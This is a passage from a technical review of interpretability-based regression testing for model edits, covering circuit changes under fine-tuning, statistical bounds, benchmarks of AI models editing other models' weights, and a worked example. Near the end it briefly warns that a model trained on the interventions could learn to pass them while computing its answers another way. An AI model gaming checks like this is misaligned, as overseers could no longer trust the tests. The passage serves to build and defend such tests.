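| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Translation | 45.7% | 84.3% |
| Translation | Question answering | 3.5% | 44.5% |
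| Sentiment | Translation | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Sentiment | Question answering | 41.9% | 83.8% |
| Translation | Sentiment | Not tested | 2.1% |

Every result is positive, but these are relative gains, and the starting point may be very low. Training Qwen2-0.5B on one sentiment dataset reduced its score on one translation dataset by 88%, to 12% of the original. A relative gain of 78% would raise that to only about 21%.

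The experiment also lacks a comparison with freezing the same number of random components, so some of the benefit could come simply from training less of the model, as in Nur'aini and colleagues' work on sentiment circuits.

### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

The kind of training may also affect how much of a circuit survives. A model can lose old abilities when it learns a new task, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and earlier work had found that reinforcement learning causes less of this than SFT. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) used either SFT or a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions.

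For each model, they trained a mask that gives every attention head a value $m_h$ between 0 and 1 and selects the heads that matter for chemistry questions. They define differential circuit vulnerability by comparing the two trained models. A head is vulnerable if

$$m_h^{\text{SFT}} < m_h^{\text{RL}} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small margin. This definition doesn't mention the base model, so a vulnerable head hasn't necessarily lost anything. If a head's value is 0.2 in the base model, 0.3 after SFT and 0.6 after reinforcement learning, it counts as vulnerable with a margin of 0.1, even though SFT increased its value.

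The base model's circuit contained 297 heads. The SFT model's circuit included 52% of these heads, and the reinforcement learning model's circuit included 68%. Circuits this large would overlap a lot by chance, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the two methods differ in how much they preserve.

| Model | Heads in its circuit | Base circuit's heads retained | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
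| SFT | About 265 of 576 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | About 296 of 576 | 68% | 51% |

The SFT model's overlap is barely above chance. SFT might have reorganised the circuit almost completely, which would contradict Gupta and Gupta's results, or the mask might select a rather different set of heads each time. Repeating the search on the base model would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

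There are two other reasons for caution. The researchers describe making the reinforcement learning model by continuing to train the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. If SFT had disrupted the circuit, the second stage must have restored part of it, which Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning can do. The circuits are also for the new task, whereas forgetting affects old abilities such as common-sense reasoning and programming. A well-preserved chemistry circuit is at best indirect evidence that the circuits for those abilities survived.

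In their experiments, the reinforcement learning model kept more of the circuit than the SFT model and reportedly forgot less, even though its predictions had moved further from the base model's. A tester can still learn from this that a small change in a model's output probabilities doesn't guarantee a small change inside it.

### When the connections change

Wang and colleagues found a different pattern in the circuit analysis behind their circuit-guided version of LoRA, described earlier. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on arithmetic, number sequences and similar tasks that the models initially did badly. At several points during training, they extracted a circuit by keeping the most important 5% of connections. In the three tasks they report in most detail, connections changed two to three times as much as components, relative to the number of each in the first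 circuit. The changes became smaller as training continued. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, while the earliest layers hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues present this as a contrast with Prakash and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning mainly adds components. They attribute the difference to earlier studies choosing tasks the base model could already do, or fine-tuning on general data. This is plausible, because a model that can already track boxes has a working circuit to build on, while one that gets most sums wrong doesn't have a good circuit to preserve. Wang and colleagues did find circuits that reproduced most of the base models' behaviour, but much of that behaviour was wrong answers.

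The two results are also compatible because one counts heads and the other counts connections. If an attention head reads from layer 5 before fine-tuning and from layer 8 afterwards, the list of important heads stays the same, but the list of connections loses one entry and gains another. Gupta and Gupta could have missed many changes of this kind, since they looked only at heads and don't claim to have found complete circuits. The circuits in Prakash and colleagues' arithmetic models had more than twice as many heads as the base model's circuit, so their connections must have changed considerably too.

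Part of the contrast between components and connections may come from how researchers count them. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. If training replaces nine of a head's ten important connections, the head still counts as unchanged. Components will therefore tend to look more stable than connections even if the changes are mostly noise.

The base model can usually already do a task that an edit is supposed to leave alone, so the studies by Prakash and colleagues and by Gupta and Gupta are the closer precedents. They suggest that most of the heads important for the task should still matter after the edit, and that losing many of them would be unusual enough to investigate. Changes in connections are harder to judge because there is much less evidence about how many to expect when a model keeps an ability.

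## Building a regression test for causal structure

Measures such as IIA and the overlap of important heads show how much a model's circuits have changed, but not whether the change is a reason to reject an edit. To decide that, a developer needs to run a fixed set of interventions on the original and edited models, and to set limits on acceptable change before seeing the results.

### Who is asking for such tests

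In *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue for standardised intervention tests to check that a circuit behaves consistently from one version of a model to the next. They see these tests as evidence for auditors, insurers and buyers, who now have to rely mostly on a model's outputs. They don't specify a test, and they say the necessary tools, training and institutions don't yet exist at scale.

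Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) say in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standardised system for auditing its experiments. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the two accounts impossible to compare. Neither Lan and colleagues nor Sengupta and colleagues describe a developer that publishes regression tests for causal structure, but they don't survey the industry, so some developers may run such tests privately.

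A more ambitious goal is certification, which means proving that an edit removes a behaviour and preserves everything else on every input in a precisely defined domain. Testing a sample of inputs can't prove this, but a developer could test every input if the domain is small. For example, there are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, so she could check every answer for a fixed wording. But an interchange intervention uses a pair of inputs, so there are about 66 million pairs to test. Larger domains require formal methods that cover all inputs at once, and standard attention is hard for these methods to handle. For current language models, a realistic test will mostly rely on samples.

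### The procedure

A developer can build such a test from existing methods in six steps:

1. List the mechanisms that should stay the same and those that the edit should change. Include close neighbours of the target, where collateral effects are most likely.
2. Run a fixed set of interventions on the base model and record the results.
3. Measure how much the results vary when nothing important has changed, by repeating the tests and by fine-tuning the base model on harmless data. Use this to set limits.
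4. Run the same interventions on the edited model.
5. Search the edited model for other routes to the old behaviour.
6. Accept the edit, reject it or collect more evidence, following rules written down before step 4.

The first three steps take most of the work, and a developer does them once for each base model. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on a large language model, but there is some evidence about its parts.

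### Checking a mechanism before recording it

If the developer misunderstands a mechanism in the base model, the test will protect the wrong thing. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026), a paper from the ICML conference, proposes "mechanistic unit tests", which try to disprove a claim about a circuit or feature. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain activation holds the sentiment of a restaurant review, because patching it from a good review makes the model call a bad one positive. The paper's four checks might then look like this:

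| Check | Invented example | Expected result if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant rewording | Change the restaurant's name | The patch still works |
| Matched negatives | Patch from "The food was not good" | The answer doesn't become positive |
| Damage elsewhere | Ask where the restaurant is | The patch doesn't affect the answer |
| Cheap alternatives | Patch the same number of random heads | The effect is smaller |

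If the second check fails, the activation probably represents the word "good" rather than the sentiment. The paper reports such failures, involving particular words and negation, in a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a very small model. The original evidence for the mechanism had not revealed them. The paper also proposes plotting the effect on the target against the damage elsewhere at several intervention strengths, because a mechanism may look specific at one strength and not at another.

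Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, offer stricter statistical tests. An ideal circuit should meet three conditions:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit alone is as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse.
- **Independence:** with the circuit disabled, the rest of the model's performance is statistically independent of the full model's.
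- **Minimality:** every connection matters more than connections on randomly added paths, which presumably do nothing.

They tested six published circuits. Two were in models that researchers had built by hand to contain them. The other four were in trained models and perform induction, IOI, completing the documentation of a Python function, and choosing a plausible end year for an event.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
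|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| End year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A developer who accepted only ideal circuits would therefore have very few to test. But the circuits that failed were still far from random, and Shi and colleagues also provide more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random ones. For a regression test, it is probably enough to record how well the circuit performs in the base model and require similar performance in the edited one.

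Using the strict tests to approve an edit would be dangerous, because their null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. With only 20 inputs, they might miss even a serious fault, and the circuit would pass. A regression test's null hypothesis should be that the edit has done too much damage, and the edit should pass only if the data rule this out.

The independence test could also help with step 5. If disabling a circuit makes the base model unable to perform an unwanted behaviour, but the edited model can still perform it, the edited model must be using another route.

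### Components that depend on the choice of prompts

The list of components in a circuit often depends on which prompts the researcher used to find it. If a head barely makes the list, a few different prompts may remove it, so its absence from the edited model's circuit would be weak evidence that the edit removed it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running any circuit-finding method many times on random subsets of the prompts. It certifies a component as in the circuit if the method includes it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, certifies it as out if the method excludes it that often, and abstains otherwise.

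If each run deletes every prompt with probability $p$, the certified decisions stay the same after up to $r$ changes to the set of prompts, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. A change means adding, removing or replacing one prompt. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the ratio is 0.598/0.105, or about 5.7, so $r$ is 5. If there are 100 prompts, each run uses only about 10 of them. With $p = 0.5$, $r$ would be 0. The guarantee also has a stated confidence level, because it relies on a limited number of runs.

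In image classifiers and GPT-2, the certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and often more accurate. Those in GPT-2 had up to 80% fewer connections with the same or higher accuracy. However, the guarantee covers changes to the prompts, not changes to the model, so it doesn't show that an edit preserved a circuit. In a regression test, a developer can use the method to decide which components to compare. If she ignores those on which the method abstained, fewer of the differences she finds will be due to the choice of prompts.

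### Counting what the model retains

von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, published in November, have a useful rule for scoring collateral effects. Their benchmark asks one language model to edit the weights of another, Gemma 3 4B, without any training. The tasks include making "saffron" mean "cube" and withholding a particular fact. Each task also comes with controls, which are questions that the edit shouldn't affect.

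They count only the controls that the model answered correctly before the edit. If $C_k$ is the set of these in group $k$, and $R_k$ is the number it still answers correctly afterwards, retention is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k R_k}{\sum_k |C_k|}$$

The model can't make up for a lost answer by getting a different one right. The overall score for an edit is retention multiplied by the gain on the target:

$$\text{reward} = r \times \max\left(0, \frac{e-b}{1-b}\right)$$

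where $b$ and $e$ are the shares of target questions answered successfully before and after. If success rises from 20% to 60% and retention is 97%, the reward is 0.5 × 0.97, or about 0.49.

| Editing model | Target successes out of 551 (104 before) | Controls retained out of 2,288 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium reasoning | 284 | 2,222 (97.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 251 | 2,268 (99.1%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 115 | 2,060 (90.0%) |
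| GLM 5.3 | 85 | 2,288 (100%) |

GLM 5.3 had perfect retention, but its edits made the model worse at the target tasks. An edit that does nothing also has perfect retention, so retention means little without the gain on the target tasks.

Pooling general and nearby controls into one retention score can hide local damage. Each task has 64 general controls, such as arithmetic and copying, and others close to the target. If an edited model keeps all 64 general controls but loses 4 of 8 nearby ones, pooled retention is 94%. In one task, Astra changed the model's answer about Intel's chief executive from Pat Gelsinger to Lip-Bu Tan, then noted that the edit could also affect answers about past chief executives. Von Csefalvay and colleagues report nearby controls separately, and a regression test should do the same.

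IWIBench checks only answers, but the same rule works for interventions:

$$r_{\text{causal}} = \frac{\text{intervention tests that both models pass}}{\text{intervention tests that the base model passes}}$$

Causal retention reveals changes that a difference in IIA can hide. If the base and edited models each pass 900 of 1,000 tests but share no failures, their IIA is the same, but the edited model passes only 800 of the 900 tests that the base model passed, so causal retention is 89%. The comparison is fair only if each test gives the same result every time it is run. If the developer samples the answers and the base model passes each test 90% of the time, it will retain only about 90% of its own passes when she runs it again. Always taking the most likely token mostly avoids this problem.

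### Setting the limits

Even harmless training changes a model a little, so a limit of zero losses would reject almost every edit. The developer can estimate the normal amount of change by fine-tuning the base model several times on ordinary text and running the whole test on each version. Using the worst result as the limit requires many fine-tuning runs to keep false failures rare. With five runs, a sixth harmless run has a one in six chance of doing worse than all of them and failing. Reducing this chance to one in twenty takes 19 runs.

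The limits may not carry over to another model. Xun (2026), in *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, trained small transformers with a set of slots for causal knowledge and measured whether different slots specialised in different types of evidence. Control models trained without type labels should have shown no specialisation. They showed none at 22.6 million parameters, but at 125 million one kind of control showed a small, consistent amount. A tester using a threshold set on the smaller model would have mistaken this for an effect of the labels. The larger models also had more slots and more types of evidence, so size may not be the cause. The result is still a good reason to measure normal variation again for each new base model.

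A limit can also be too loose to catch real damage. Lan and colleagues recommend running interpretability methods on cases where they should fail, such as random models or scrambled labels. The equivalent here is to deliberately damage the base model, for instance by disabling half the heads in a circuit, and check that the test rejects it.

Setting the rules in advance prevents a developer from moving the limits after a disappointing result. Xun archived the pass marks before the data came in. When the 125-million-parameter control models exceeded their limit, Xun suspended the claim and later repeated the experiment with new models and more data, without lowering the pass marks.

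### How many tests are enough

Suppose a developer runs 300 intervention tests that the base model passed, and the edited model passes them all. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

She can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

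This holds only if the tests are independent and come from the range of inputs she wants to draw conclusions about. If the 300 tests are 10 sentence templates with 30 names each, and failures affect whole templates, she effectively has 10 tests. Even if none of them fail, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

It also requires fixing the number of tests in advance. A developer who checks the results after every 50 tests and stops as soon as they look good gives luck several chances to pass a bad edit. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, solves this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at them. For any score between 0 and 1, the simplest version puts the true average within

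$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

of the observed average for every $n$ at once, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The trick is to give each possible stopping point a small part of the permitted error, so that the parts add up to $\delta$. After 1,000 tests at 95% confidence, the interval extends 9.5 percentage points either way, compared with 4.3 for the corresponding interval with a fixed number of tests.

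That is a lot of extra testing for the option to stop early. Asiaee's preferred version usually needs far fewer tests because it adapts to how much the scores vary. One experiment tested whether restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small recovers at least 90% of its normal preference for the right name on the IOI task. The simple version needed 1,875 tests to certify this, and the adaptive one needed 102.

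A developer may also want to concentrate on interventions that look likely to fail. To keep this from distorting the average, Asiaee draws some tests from the original distribution and some from the suspicious cases, then weights each result to correct for how its test was chosen. This helped find failures, but when the model was already doing well, it could take about twice as many tests to certify the result.

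The result depends heavily on which interventions the developer chooses. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee tested a simplified version of one layer by swapping some of its activations between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified version agreed with the original 98.4% of the time. At 50%, it agreed only 55.9% of the time. A regression test therefore has to fix the strength and type of its interventions, or a developer could get an edit to pass by using weaker ones. Asiaee also points out that the statistics can't show that the chosen score measures the right thing.

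### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to stop a model from accepting a user's wrong answer to a sum. When a user writes "I think 31 + 46 is 79", the base model often agrees. She edits a small set of weights and wants to claim that she has removed this behaviour without harming anything related.

She wants to change the mechanism by which the user's wrong answer influences the model's answer, and to keep three others. The model uses these three to add three numbers by first calculating a partial sum, to work out which name to use in IOI sentences, and to copy numbers from a document in the prompt. The copying mechanism is closely related to the one she wants to change because both take a number from the prompt.

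For each mechanism, she collects 300 independent pairs of inputs on which the base model gives the predicted answer after a patch. For the mechanism she wants to change, she replaces the activation for "79" with one from a run in which the user suggested 74, and the base model then answers 74.

Five harmless fine-tunes each fail between 0 and 4 of the 300 tests for each mechanism she wants to keep. She decides to tolerate a true failure rate of up to 5%, and to pass a mechanism only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is below 5%, which allows up to 8 failures. For the mechanism she wants to change, the patch should still work in fewer than 10% of cases. The edit has to pass for every mechanism, so if any one mechanism's true rate is above its limit, the edit has at most a 5% chance of passing overall.

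She then runs the tests on the edited model:

| Mechanism | Goal | Result out of 300 | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding with a partial sum | Keep | 0 failures | 1.0% | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Keep | 3 failures | 2.6% | Pass |
| Copying from a document | Keep | 11 failures | 6.0% | Inconclusive |
| Following a wrong suggestion | Change | Patch still works 12 times | 6.4% | Pass |

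The 11 failures are 3.7% of the tests, but with only 300 tests the true rate could be above 5%. If the same share had failed in 900 tests, which is 33 failures, the upper bound would have been 4.9% and the mechanism would have passed. She can't keep adding tests until the mechanism passes unless she planned for this, either with a confidence sequence or by dividing the permitted error between two rounds.

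Next, she looks for other routes. She writes 300 new prompts in which the wrong answer appears in a note from the user's colleague rather than in the user's own words. The base model accepts it 180 times and the edited model 66 times. When she disables the old route completely in the edited model, it still accepts the wrong answer 61 times, so most of the remaining behaviour doesn't depend on that route. She searches again and finds a group of heads in later layers that carries it. Patching the same heads in the base model has a similar effect, so the edit probably missed this route rather than creating it.

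She rejects the edit because it reduces the behaviour without removing it, and she can't yet rule out that it damages copying too much. If only the original wording mattered, she might accept a narrower claim about the same edit once she had resolved the doubt about copying. She should test any new version on new input pairs, because choosing an edit that does well on these pairs would make the bounds too optimistic.

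### Edits whose limits follow from the design

Sometimes the structure of a model guarantees that an edit can't affect certain inputs. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, November 2026) gives an example. In it, GPT-6 Astra edited π0.5, a 3.62-billion-parameter model that controls a robot in a simulator. The robot could turn on a stove when asked in familiar words, but when asked to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate.

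Astra changed 65 of the 257,152 rows in the table that gives each token its starting vector, moving the vectors of unfamiliar words towards those of familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on 765 reworded instructions that Astra hadn't seen.

| Instructions | Success before | Success after | Failures repaired | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an edited token (335) | 74.3% | 87.5% | 48 | 4 |
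| Without an edited token (430) | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0 | 0 |

The model looks up only the rows for tokens in the instruction. If the edit changed none of those rows, and the image and random noise are also the same, every later calculation receives the same numbers as before and the model must produce the same actions. The 430 instructions with no change therefore mainly confirm that the software worked as intended. Treated as a sample, they would support only the weaker conclusion that the true rate of change is below about 0.7%.

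The guarantee doesn't cover instructions that contain an edited token, and all four lost successes came from such instructions. Two involved espresso makers and salad dressing. Moving the same rows by the same distance in random directions didn't improve success, so the direction of the edit mattered.

The same argument fails for the many language models that use one table both to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. Gemma 3 4B is one of them, and in IWIBench, Astra made all its edits to that shared table. Changing a word's row also changes the word's score on every prompt, including prompts that don't contain it.

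Zhang and colleagues also found a source of false alarms. Two simulator runs from the same starting point could produce slightly different images, which might change the outcome even on an instruction that the edit couldn't affect. When they replayed 22 saved inputs exactly, both versions of the model chose identical actions. A regression test should likewise replay saved inputs to check whether the edit caused a difference.

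Xun's typed mechanism library goes further by keeping causal knowledge in separate slots that a developer can edit directly, for example to reverse the sign of a causal link. In three models with about 125 million parameters each, the edits caused exactly zero measured collateral change. Xun also restored every bit to its old value when undoing edits, with no failures in 250 single edits and 1,000 stacked edits per model.

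However, the edits hardly affected the models' answers either. The largest output change measured in that test was 0.0000034. The slots helped route information inside the model, but the answers didn't depend on the causal links stored in them. Xun acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the library can edit behaviour. The results show that exact checks are possible when the edited state is separate from the rest of the model, but collateral effects are much easier to avoid when an edit has almost no effect.

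### When the regression test is wrong

A good edit can fail the regression test because it improves a circuit. In Prakash and colleagues' arithmetic models, for example, useful extra heads made the old circuit look less faithful. When software developers change a program's output on purpose, they review the difference and approve a new reference result. A developer could do the same for a circuit if patching shows that the old variables still work and that the new heads have the same function. Approving the new circuit just because the benchmark score went up would defeat the purpose of testing causal structure.

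An edit can also invalidate tests that use SAE features, because it may change what a feature does or move the information to a direction that the dictionary doesn't cover. Low reconstruction error doesn't rule this out, so steering with each feature in the original and edited models and comparing the results is a better check. Training a new SAE on the edited model wouldn't show whether this had happened, since its features might differ from the old ones anyway. Tests that use directions learned for one variable, or that patch a whole activation, don't need a dictionary.

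The compute required depends mostly on how much searching the developer does. The worked example has 1,200 pairs, each needing a source run and a patched run, so testing a new edit takes 2,400 model runs and testing five harmless fine-tunes takes another 12,000. Searching for a new route by patching 208 attention heads separately on 300 pairs takes more than 62,000 runs. A developer can sensibly run the fixed tests on every edit and the full search only on those that pass. For most behaviours, however, working out the mechanism and deciding which of several explanations that fit the evidence to test will probably take much more effort than running the tests.

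The test becomes less useful if developers optimise for it, which can happen even if they never train on it. If a developer tries 20 edits that each do slightly too much damage, and each has a 5% chance of passing, she should expect about one to pass by luck. She can correct for this by demanding a higher confidence level, or by testing the chosen edit once more on new inputs. Training on the interventions is worse, because the model could learn to respond correctly to them while computing its ordinary answers in another way. Developers should therefore keep at least some of the mechanisms and intervention methods out of both training and the selection of edits. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. That risk would grow if buyers or regulators required a pass.
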